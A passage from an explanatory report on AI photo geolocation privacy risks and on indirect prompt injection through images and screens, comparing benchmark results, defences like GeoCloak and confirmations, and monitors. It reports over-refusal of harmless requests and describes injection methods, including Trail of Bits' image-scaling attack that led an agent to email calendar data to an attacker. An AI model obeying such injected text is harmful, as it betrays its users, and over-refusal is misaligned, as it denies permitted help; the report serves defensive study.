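Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared how often Gemini 2.5 Pro used each clue with its average error when it did. Building style came up in 97% of cases, so it can hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones. Errors were smallest when Gemini mentioned a station, bus stop or airport, and next smallest when it mentioned written text. Vehicles came up least often, and errors were large when they did, partly because Google blurs licence plates in Street View.

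The clues behind precise answers differ from those behind approximate ones. In Shi and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash mentioned signs in 69% of the cases where it came within 1 km, and small items of street infrastructure in 66%. For photos it placed only roughly, it most often mentioned the type of environment, the plants and the climate. One legible sign in the background can therefore reveal the street where a photo was taken.

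All these counts rely on what the models wrote about their reasoning, which isn't always true. Zhang and Cheng, for instance, describe Gemini checking its guesses against Google Maps and Street View, but the FlagEval team found that Gemini models sometimes make up searches.

Luo and colleagues tested the role of clues more directly by covering them up. o3 correctly located a photo of a church with a distinctive steel cross in Suzhou, China. With the cross hidden, o3 could name only the city, which it inferred from the water and the skyline. In photos with several good clues, hiding one often made no difference.

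### Closed and open models on newer photo sets

On DoxBench, the two Llama models were clearly less accurate than the best closed models. Jiang, Li and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026). They tested the models on PAVED, their set of 2,524 street photos from places where people had checked in on the app Foursquare, and on IM2GPS3K, an older public set. The last row shows Gemini 3 Flash with GeoPAVE, their system for checking the model's guesses against web searches and map data.

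| Model | PAVED, within 500 m | PAVED, within 25 km | IM2GPS3K, within 500 m | IM2GPS3K, within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 39.4% | 19.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 57.5% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.9% | 54.7% | 15.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 2.4% | 26.9% | 6.9% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with GeoPAVE | 16.9% | 60.0% | 15.9% | 52.3% |

Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, was less accurate than every closed model on both sets. The gap was widest at short distances on PAVED, where Gemini 3 Flash came within 500 metres six times as often as Qwen. GeoPAVE's checks added 2 points there, much less than the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.5.

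The ranking of the closed models depends on the photo set. Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5.5 by almost 10 points at locating photos within 500 metres on PAVED, but lost by about 4 on IM2GPS3K. Shi and colleagues point out that many IM2GPS3K photos show landmarks. The set has also been public for years, so models may have seen some of the photos in training.

Special training can bring open models closer to closed ones. *GeoVista* (2025) presents a small open model trained to search the web and reports that it performed on par with closed models by most measures. In Jiang and colleagues' test on PAVED, GeoVista located 39% of photos to within 25 km, matching GPT-5.5, but only 1.6% to within 500 metres.

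A model that locates photos less accurately is safer, so the open models appear safer here than they did on jailbreaks. But anyone can make an open model more accurate by retraining it on millions of photos with known locations.

### From staged Californian photos to ordinary ones

DoxBench may overstate the risk for a typical photo in some ways. Luo and colleagues deliberately included house numbers, licence plates and other identifying details, which many people's photos lack. They also left out private home interiors for legal and ethical reasons, so DoxBench has no photos like bedroom selfies, which would usually be harder to locate.

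In other ways the test understates the risk. The models received one photo and no information about the person in it. Real stalkers often already know the victim's city, and they can combine clues from many posts.

Results from outside California suggest that the ability isn't specific to the state. Of the 50 scenes from across the United States, Gemini 2.5 Pro located 14% to within 564 metres and o3 located 16%, close to their DoxBench results. Shi and colleagues used photos from six regions of the world, though 199 of the 525 were from North America and only 39 from Africa. The North American photos include 97 from DoxBench, so the study's results aren't fully independent of the DoxBench results.

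Accuracy was much higher on panoramas from large cities. Zhang and Cheng picked random points near the centres of the world's 1,000 most populous cities and joined Street View pictures taken in four directions at each point. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of 300 panoramas within 1 km of the correct location, QvQ-Max 28%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking 26%. The 49% figure is not an estimate for ordinary photos, because a panorama shows far more shop signs than a selfie and a 1 km circle has about three times the area of the one in the Californian law.

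Gemini's mean error was 141 km, but its median error appears to be only 1.1 km. (The table labels the second number a standard deviation, which can't be right, because the matching column for scores between 0 and 5,000 contains values near 5,000.) Zhang and Cheng say this gap arises because a model gets very close when it recognises a decisive clue but may pick the wrong country when it finds none. The mean error is therefore a poor guide to the error on any particular photo.

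The source of the pictures can matter more than the choice of model. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested models with web search on images from YouTube and the Chinese video site Bilibili. At the strictest level of accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro located 66% of the YouTube images and 6% of those from Bilibili, while GPT-5 located 64% and 2%. In *Thinking with Map* (2026), o3 located 33% of the images in one benchmark and 10% in another at the shortest distance measured.

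Some of this variation may come from photos in the models' training data. *LocationAgent* (2026) reports that small models trained for this task placed 40% to 60% of the photos in older public benchmarks within 25 km. On a new benchmark they placed only 13% and 21%, while closed models placed around 40%. The DoxBench photos were new when Luo and colleagues tested the models, so memorised pictures can't explain those results. The team has since published the photos, and a later model might do better on them because they were in its training data.

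None of these photo sets is a random sample of what people post, so they can't show what share of a typical user's pictures a model could trace to a street. Researchers could measure this by asking volunteers for every photo they posted in a year, testing models on them, and reporting refusals separately from wrong answers.

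## Photo location in public use, and attempts to prevent it

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and by 17 April people were uploading street scenes and holiday pictures to ChatGPT and asking it to name the place. The technology site BGR (2025) reported the trend the same day and listed shop signs, street markings and menus among the clues the models used. On 18 April, PetaPixel compared the trend to the game GeoGuessr and tested ChatGPT on some of its own pictures in *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025). Much of the coverage expressed unease because the same method works on a stranger's photos.

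The posts show that ChatGPT can name a place from an ordinary photo, but not how often it succeeds, because few people post failures. If 10,000 people each tried one photo and ChatGPT got 2% of them strikingly right, 200 people would have a success to share, and hardly anyone would hear about the other 9,800 attempts.

The ability also predated the craze. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* cites the news site TechCrunch as saying that ChatGPT could do this before o3. Alan Ritter, a researcher at Georgia Tech, recalls OpenAI claiming that an earlier model, GPT-4 Vision, could recognise little more than a city or a famous monument, but his team found that it could do much better. On DoxBench, too, the older-style GPT-4.1 nearly matched o3. In April 2025, the way ChatGPT used the models' knowledge probably changed more than the knowledge itself.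 According to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, ChatGPT now examined parts of a picture separately and used what it found in a web search.

### Ruling out hidden hints

Phones often store GPS coordinates in a photo's EXIF data, the technical details saved with the picture, so a model could appear to recognise a place when it had only read the coordinates. In a post that The Statesman reprinted, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he removed the location data before asking o3 to "geoguess this" and still found the results "very freaky".

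ChatGPT may also have information about where its user lives from past conversations. heise online reported that it didn't seem to draw on them, but the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, says he had to turn off ChatGPT's memory to stop it from using his earlier chats. Some of the successes people posted may therefore be partly due to information from earlier chats, which a stalker would rarely have when trying to locate a stranger's photo.

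Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player rated just below the top division, planted false coordinates in photos. Willison reported that when Patterson reminded o3 to read the EXIF data, it placed the coordinates in suburban Bangkok but identified the scene as Andean coffee country. So o3 can reject coordinates that clash with the scene, though it might still use correct ones. o3 also beat Patterson over five rounds, but so narrowly that one different photo could have reversed the result. It made the better guess in two rounds and won on points because those two guesses were so close to the true locations.

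### Bellingcat's holiday photos

Photos from many countries are a better test, because knowing where the user lives helps little with them. In June 2025, Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who often need to establish where a picture was taken, tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photos. The photos came from every continent, and some showed no road, sign or building. Bellingcat also ran them through Google Lens, Google's reverse image search, for comparison.

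*AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (The Map Room, 2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the rest did worse. This makes the April results look less dramatic, since anyone could already use Lens. But holiday photos may favour Lens, because other tourists have often photographed the same places, while far fewer people have published pictures of an ordinary back garden.

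Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models and 20 of the photos, leaving out five that it had since published. It scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and detail. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's report, ranks Google's AI Mode first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the winner in June, even in Thinking mode. o4-mini-high had correctly named one city street that GPT-5 Thinking placed in the wrong country. Only AI Mode identified a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Many older models had picked another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, and GPT-5 Thinking and Pro picked France.

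On DoxBench, by contrast, GPT-5 located more photos precisely than o4-mini did. Bellingcat tested only 20 photos, and it ran the models in ChatGPT, where they had tools and OpenAI had tuned GPT-5 to answer faster or slower as needed, whereas Luo and colleagues sent their photos through the API without image tools or web search. GPT-5 may have had as much knowledge of places as its predecessor but applied less effort to each photo in Bellingcat's test.

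Most of the models made up an answer at least once, and even the best were sometimes confidently wrong. Journalists can catch these errors by checking the answers. In a comment that Willison reposted, Bellingcat founder Eliot Higgins compared the new models to an electric whisk because they speed up the work but someone still has to check the result. A stalker may be less careful, and a wrong address could lead him to the home of someone who was not in the photo.

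### What the developers say and test

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the worries by telling TechCrunch that image reasoning would help with accessibility, research and emergency response. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, and that it monitored for abuse.

Identifying where a photo was taken could help rescuers find a lost hiker who has just enough signal to send one picture, or tell a blind person which street corner their phone is pointing at. But a stalker can ask the same question about the same kind of picture. Shi and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice estimate that 2.7 million people in the country were stalked using technology in 2019. That figure covers technology of every kind and predates these models, so it indicates how many people might be at risk but doesn't measure how many stalkers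 have used a chatbot to find someone.

Despite the refusals OpenAI described, o3 gave an address for 88% of a sample of photos showing a recognisable person at a home when Luo and colleagues tested it before adding any defence. Many of those addresses would have been wrong, but a model that refused such requests to protect privacy wouldn't have given one.

OpenAI's safety tests for o3 were unlikely to reveal that the model could work out where a photo was taken. They check whether it names people in photos, guesses at their jobs or characters, or gives out personal data in reply to text requests. The system card lists no safety test in which a user asks where a photo was taken, so a model could score perfectly on refusing to name people in photos and still tell users what street they live on.

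The image tests in the vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card and in Google's model cards don't measure whether the models follow any rules on location requests, though either company may have such rules elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) treats locating photos as a surveillance skill. Its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, placed 24% of 6,000 Flickr photos within 1 km without tools. The company argues that the work of finding people, more than secrecy, has protected most of them until now. The information was often available, but an analyst had to spend hours putting it together.

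Anthropic says it has added classifiers, which are models that detect and block certain uses, to guard against surveillance and weapons development. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance among seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The photo test measured how well the models could locate pictures, so it does not show how often Claude would refuse a suspicious request.

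Even if closed models refused to locate photos, a stalker could also use other tools. In Anthropic's test, the open model Kimi K3 placed 17% of the photos within 1 km, almost as many as Claude Opus 5 with 18%, and anyone can run Kimi K3 without Anthropic's classifiers. This is a good reason to protect the photo itself, which would work whatever model the stalker used.

### Filters, blurring and noise

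Luo and colleagues tested five defences on DoxBench photos. The simplest, Meta's filter Llama Guard 4, labelled every photo and its question safe, even when the photo showed a person at home. The filter is useless for preventing photo location because the question "Where is it?" is innocent and pictures of houses are not forbidden.

The team also blurred the revealing details by hand. On average across o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of photos located within 564 metres fell from 37% to 11%, though Gemini still located a quarter of them within that distance. The median error for o3 rose from 240 metres to 5.7 km. The team judged the protection limited because the models could still use other clues, but these figures are more encouraging than that judgement. The percentages suggest that the test used only about 20 photos, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

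Random noise, like the grain in a photo taken in poor light, gave inconsistent protection. In one picture it made o3 misread the street names "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood", so it guessed the wrong location. With more noise, o3's guesses sometimes improved again, apparently because it stopped relying on the text and used the rest of the scene. A distinctive rock formation remained recognisable at the highest noise setting. Moderate noise made photos of homes harder to locate, but not photos of people in public places.

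Luo and colleagues also tried adding noise calculated to make a model refuse. They designed it on the open model MiniGPT-4 to produce the reply "Sorry, I can not help with that", and applied it to five photos. The closed models still gave addresses for most of the photos, which the team took as a sign of weak protection, but none of the addresses was within 564 metres of the true location, and the median errors were between 37 and 93 km. The larger problem was that the noise damaged the pictures. Both o3 and Gemini could answer simple questions about the original photos, such as what was written on a road sign, but failed on all five after the noise was added.

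### Rewriting the clues

Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to mislead the models without spoiling the photo. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain that covering a clue often isn't enough because the model can use the others. When they removed a Tiffany & Co. shopfront from a photo of a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, the model still named Columbus. It chose Coral Gables, Florida, after they added a plaque with the name of the Cuban writer José Martí.

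GeoCloak uses o3 to find the clues in a photo and rank them by the score

0.8(1 − *v*) + 0.2*r*

where *v* is the relative size of the clue in the picture and *r* is o3's estimate of how much it reveals, both from 0 to 1. An image editor then makes three versions of the photo, one with the top clue removed, one with it replaced and one with a false clue added. o3 guesses the location of each, and GeoCloak keeps the version whose guess is farthest from o3's guess for the original.

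The score is weighted heavily towards small clues. A shopfront that gives the place away (*r* = 1) and has a size of 0.3 scores 0.76, while a detail that reveals nothing (*r* = 0) and has a size of 0.02 scores 0.78. Even so, the ranking helps, as o3 named the right city for 9% of the photos when GeoCloak edited the top-ranked clue and for 16% when it edited a random one.

Adding false clues reduced o3's accuracy more than removing clues did. The model named the right city for 29% of the photos when they were unedited, 22% when the clue was always removed, and 13% when a false clue was always added.

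GeoShift, a method from Shi and colleagues, chooses a specific false location. A model first lists what should stay the same, such as the climate, plants and density of buildings, and looks for another place that fits. It then plans small changes that suggest that place, about three per photo on average, which can include a faint watermark naming it.

The table shows how often models found the right place before and after editing. For GeoCloak, "street" and "city" mean that the model named the right street or city. For GeoShift, they mean that the model's guess was within 1 km or 25 km, respectively.

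| Defence | Model | Street, before | Street, after | City, before | City, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCloak | GPT-5 | 13.5% | 3.1% | 32.2% | 9.5% |
| GeoCloak | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.1% | 3.0% | 44.6% | 11.8% |
| GeoCloak | Claude Opus 4 | 10.2% | 2.4% | 21.1% | 5.3% |
| GeoShift | GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 2.5% | 48.4% | 9.1% |
| GeoShift | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 3.8% | 58.5% | 12.0% |

GeoCloak and GeoShift each prevented more than three quarters of the successful street-level identifications. Their edits also worked on models that weren't used to make them. GeoCloak used only o3 to plan and choose its edits, and GeoShift used Gemini 3 Flash for the results shown here, so the protection evidently doesn't depend on knowing which model a stalker will use.

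Xu and colleagues used 172 DoxBench photos, all from the groups that show people in public places or reflections. They used none from the groups that show homes, so the results are less reassuring for those photos, which matter most. The newest closed model they tested was GPT-5, which was more than a year old when the study appeared. Newer models may be harder to fool if they know more places and notice when a sign doesn't fit its surroundings.

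An attacker who expects false clues could also look for them. Shi and colleagues tested this by telling the attacking model to discard clues that conflicted with the rest, or to give several possible locations. Both helped the attacker somewhat, but they report that GeoShift still prevented most precise guesses. An attacker with several photos from the same account could also notice that something was wrong if the edits pointed to different false places.

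### The cost to the picture

Xu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers whether photos looked natural, without telling them which had been edited. The volunteers called 98% of the originals natural, compared with 85% of the GeoCloak versions, 31% of those with random noise and 2% of those with noise calculated to mislead models.

Shi and colleagues measured the change with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares an edited picture with the original pixel by pixel. For brightness values from 0 to 255, it is

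PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / *e*)

where *e* is the typical error per pixel (the root mean square). GeoShift averaged 33.8 decibels when Gemini planned the edits, equivalent to an error of about 5 brightness levels. When the open model Qwen3-VL-30B planned them, it averaged 19.6 decibels, or about 27 levels, and the protection was weaker too. Gemini 3 Flash then came within 1 km for 9% of the photos instead of 4%.

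However, PSNR is a poor measure of whether a picture is still accurate. Changing the name on a distant street sign alters very few pixels, but the photo then gives false information about where it was taken. That may not matter for a selfie, but it matters a great deal for a picture of a protest or an air strike, where journalists like those at Bellingcat rely on such details to check a claim. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their method to manipulate the context of an image.

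Money is a smaller obstacle. GeoShift cost about 6 cents and took 36 seconds per photo with Gemini, or 3 cents and 55 seconds with Qwen. GeoCloak needs about 75 seconds of image editing on a data-centre chip and five or six requests to o3. As tested, both methods send the photo to a company's servers, and GeoShift also gives its planning model the true location, which someone who wants to keep an address private might reasonably object to. Shi and colleagues suggest running everything on the user's own computer, but the Qwen version in their test still used Google's image editor.

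### Telling acceptable requests from intrusive ones

Luo and colleagues' fifth defence was an instruction that described the three levels of privacy risk in DoxBench and told the model to refuse questions about photos that fit any of them. The team also included harmless photos to see whether the model would still answer when it should. The table shows the share of photos for which each model gave an address, before and after the instruction.

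| Model | Harmless photos | Person in public | Home | Person at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% → 32% | 92% → 8% | 100% → 2% | 88% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 98% | 96% → 78% | 98% → 78% | 100% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% → 82% | 88% → 62% | 68% → 4% | 70% → 10% |

o3 protected homes almost completely but stopped answering most of the harmless questions. GPT-4.1 did the reverse. Luo and colleagues call its behaviour more balanced, which is generous for a model that still gave an address for more than half of the photos of people at home. Gemini came closest to telling the two apart, since it answered most harmless questions and withheld nearly all addresses for homes. It did less well with people in public places, perhaps because those photos look much like ordinary holiday pictures.

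Gemini's result shows that a closed model can recognise a home and act on an instruction to protect it. But the developer, or whoever runs the app, has to include that instruction, and a stalker who uses the API directly can leave it out. The protection is then lost unless the developer has also built the rule into the model's training or a filter.

Such a rule would also refuse many more harmless users than stalkers. Suppose one location request in 1,000 comes from a stalker with a photo of someone at home, and the rest involve harmless photos. At Gemini's rates, the rule would withhold the address from the stalker 90% of the time and from the others 18% of the time. It would therefore refuse about 200 harmless requests for every stalker it stopped. A developer might accept this for exact addresses, but probably not for every question about where a photo was taken.

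Luo and colleagues also judged each request by the photo alone. The same photo of a house, with the same question, could come from its owner, an estate agent, a relative trying to identify an old family home or a former partner looking for someone who has moved away. They asked the same question every time, so their test couldn't show whether a model would notice a suspicious reason or believe an innocent one that a stalker had invented.

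A model could instead limit how precise its answers are. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Mendes and colleagues (2024) on controlling how much a model reveals at different geographic levels. Naming only the town would be enough for many people sorting old holiday photos and would help a stalker much less, but rescuers looking for a lost hiker would need a more precise location.

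## Instructions hidden in images and on screens

Unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the user, an indirect prompt injection comes from someone else and targets the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to pay the bill in a scanned letter, and small print in the scan might contain an instruction to send the user's last ten emails to an unfamiliar address. The model receives the request and the small print in one input and may treat both as commands from the user.

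Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps only a little here, because people often have good reasons to forward emails. The model has to work out who gave the instruction, ignore it if it came from the letter, and still pay the bill.

Hidden instructions are most dangerous when the model can act. Anthropic notes that an agent operating a web browser can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker could exploit any of these. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that one malicious text on a public page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

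### o3 Operator

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent with its own browser, in January 2025. It looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, so hostile text on a web page reaches it as part of a picture. In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the underlying GPT-4o model with a version of o3. OpenAI (2025) compared the two versions in an addendum to the o3 system card:

| Test | GPT-4o version | o3 version |
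|---|---|---|
| Refused illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refused prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refused to search for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% |
| Refused harmless tasks (lower is better) | 30% | 13% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
| Susceptible to injected instructions (lower is better) | 23% | 20% |

The o3 version refused every harmful task in the test and also refused fewer than half as many harmless ones. OpenAI wants Operator to ask its user before submitting a purchase or sending an email, which gives the user a chance to stop an action that a web page has prompted. The o3 version asked before every financial transaction in the test, so the 6% of confirmations it missed were for other kinds of action.

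The fall in susceptibility from 23% to 20% could be chance. By the formula used earlier for OpenAI's image scores, a difference of that size would be significant only with about 1,440 or more attacks per version, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it used. The o3 version improved much more at resisting jailbreaks, which come from the user rather than a third party. On StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreaks, it gave unsafe answers 3% of the time, compared with 63% for the GPT-4o version.

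The 20% figure is for the model alone. OpenAI's main defence is a separate monitor that examines the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it looks suspicious. The addendum doesn't include the share of attacks the monitor catches. On some websites, such as email, the user also has to watch the agent work.

OpenAI also checked nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and found a low remaining risk. Nine is a small sample, since an agent that leaks data one time in ten would leak nothing in nine scenarios 39% of the time.

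Confirmations remain useful with newer models. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra after OpenAI gave them a policy on when to ask the user.

### What Astra's 99.79% covers

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's main test of indirect injection, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the same 3.77% success rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

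OpenAI describes these attacks as malicious instructions in third-party content, which could mean the text of an email, a file or a screenshot. It doesn't say whether any of them arrived as images. The improvement may well extend to images, but the published result doesn't show that.

The attacks in this test also came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train its models, including Astra. In the section on prompt injection, OpenAI doesn't mention a held-out attacker like the one in its text jailbreak test.

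Results for the GPT-5.6 family suggest that this matters. Luna, the smallest model, failed least often on OpenAI's indirect attacks, at 2.94%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. Anthropic tested the same three models with attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan and found the reverse order. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol.

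OpenAI worked with Gray Swan too, on a set of 1,810 attacks covering coding, tools and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Since the set includes computer use, some attacks may have reached the models through screenshots, but OpenAI gives no separate result for them.

In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task came across a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to draw out bad behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate for ordinary browsing. Still, Sol failed far more often in this set-up than against GPT-Red's attacks, more than 96% of which it had resisted.

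### Claude with and without extended thinking

Anthropic reports computer use, where Claude operates a graphical interface, separately from browser use. For computer use, an automated attacker from Gray Swan refined its attacks directly on the 14 test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For browser use, Claude faced attacks by professional testers in 129 environments, with 10 attempts at each. These attacks reached Claude through either screenshots or a tool that reads the page, and Anthropic doesn't report the two separately.

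The table comes from the July 2026 card for Opus 5 and shows the models without added safeguards. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Extended thinking | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | On | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 0.39%, 1 of 14 | 4.30%, 15 of 129 |
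| Opus 4.8 | On | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 6.21%, 9 of 14 | 17.8%, 60 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 6.04%, 7 of 14 | 1.01%, 7 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | On | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |

Thinking had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded. In the browser, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 environments with thinking on and 60 with it off, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. In Anthropic's coding tests, thinking cut the success rate against the same model from 17.44% of attempts to 7.03%. Thinking seems to have made Sonnet 5 safer in computer use and made little difference to Opus 5 in any setting.

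With thinking on, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 on computer use succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker's success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, a difference the average doesn't show. With so few scenarios, the share of similar ones that this attacker could break might be anywhere from about 1% to 31%.

Even so, Anthropic's models have probably improved a great deal. VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases, which would match 11 of 14 scenarios. If Anthropic has kept the scenarios the same, the number in which the attacker succeeded fell to 7 with Opus 4.8 and 1 with Opus 5.

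Gray Swan's collected attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Astra's rate was 8.5%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used a larger set of attacks. OpenAI's set may be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% on that set and 20.0% on Anthropic's.

Anthropic's products add probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions, and an optional auto mode also blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 (0 out of 129), a result consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in more than half of the environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode, so the safeguards can provide most of the protection. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, therefore gives the model too much credit.

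For Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, the probes seem to be weaker in computer use, where the agent depends most on pictures. They prevented 55% to 76% of the successful attempts in coding but only 28% to 40% in computer use. For Mythos 5, they helped more in computer use than in coding. The probes may miss text in screenshots more often than plain text, but the difference may also come from the attacks. The attacker had refined its computer-use attacks on the test scenarios, while the coding attacks came from work on earlier models.

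Opus 5's results are no longer the newest. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on prompt injection, which is listed in the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Google's layers of defence

Google's agents face the same problem. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes a model that takes screenshots as input and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* lists three main risks: deliberate misuse, unexpected behaviour by the model, and prompt injection and online scams. Google has since built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Quiros (2026) announced in June in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

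In November 2026, Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* described several layers of protection. Classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before they reach the part of Gemini that plans the work. The model then does its own check for signs of injection. Google concedes that no detector catches every attempt, so fixed rules outside the model also limit which addresses Gemini can open or send data to. Another agent reviews proposed actions and should ask the user before any with serious consequences go ahead.

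The fixed rules are a sensible addition because they work even if the attack has completely fooled the model. But Google gives no attack success rates in its description, with the model's thinking on or off, so readers can't tell how much each layer contributes.

Anthropic included Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Gray Swan comparison but warned that the model's result wasn't directly comparable, because contestants had used it to develop some of the attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates as high as 92% against a group of older models that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

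### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Many products shrink large images before passing them to a model. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, which can turn a fine pattern into something different, as when a striped shirt seems to shimmer on television. Even a careful user who inspects a picture before uploading it might therefore miss an instruction that appears only in the smaller version. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the idea for this attack to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig in Germany.

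In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits reported a prompt injection attack using pictures that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions once a product had shrunk them. The attack worked on Gemini's website and API, Google's command-line tool for Gemini, its developer platform Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI product from another company.

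In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool one of these pictures, and the agent sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The team had connected the tool to other apps through Zapier, a service whose default settings approved every action without asking the user. A confirmation like Operator's would have given the user a chance to stop the email.

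SecurityWeek notes that the victim may never see the shrunken picture. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original while the model received the shrunken version. A filter that checked only the original could also miss the hidden text.

Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible on real products but gave no success rates. It had to work out how each product resized images before it could attack. Its post contains no reply from Google or Genspark. Google later listed files among the things its classifiers scan, but didn't specify whether they check an image before or after resizing.

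The company recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the exact image the model will receive. It considers broader protections against injection more important, such as requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This requirement would also help against hostile text that is visible at full size but goes unnoticed.

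### Five hundred attacks at 0.2%

A failure rate of 0.2% per attack looks very low. It is close to Astra's 0.21% in OpenAI's test and equal to Anthropic's figure for a single Gray Swan attempt on Opus 5. If an agent meets 500 independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, the chance of at least one failure would pass 50% after about 18 attacks. At Astra's rate, this would take about 330.

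Most web pages contain no attack. If one page in 1,000 does, an agent reading 50 pages a day would take 27 years to read 500,000 pages and encounter 500 attacks. At the same rate, the agents of 10,000 people would together encounter 500 attacks in a day, and on average one of those attacks would succeed.

As with jailbreaks, real attempts aren't fully independent. In the Gray Swan results that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99%.

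The lack of independence makes a long run without any failure more likely, but it doesn't reduce the average number of victims. Suppose 500 agents running the same model read the same hostile page, which has a 0.2% chance of fooling all of them and otherwise fools none. The average is still one victim per page, but each successful attack has 500 victims.

The harm also depends on what the agent can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could cause. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If an agent fails a tenth as often as its predecessor but can do ten times as much damage, the expected harm is the same.

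## Tests of virology knowledge that use laboratory images

A model that refuses harmful requests may still know enough to help someone cause serious harm if its safeguards fail. Developers therefore test what their models know about virology, including whether they can tell from a photo or figure why an experiment failed. These tests measure how good a model's help would be, whereas OpenAI's tests of forbidden image requests check whether the model withholds help. A higher score means the model is more useful to honest researchers and potentially more dangerous if misused.

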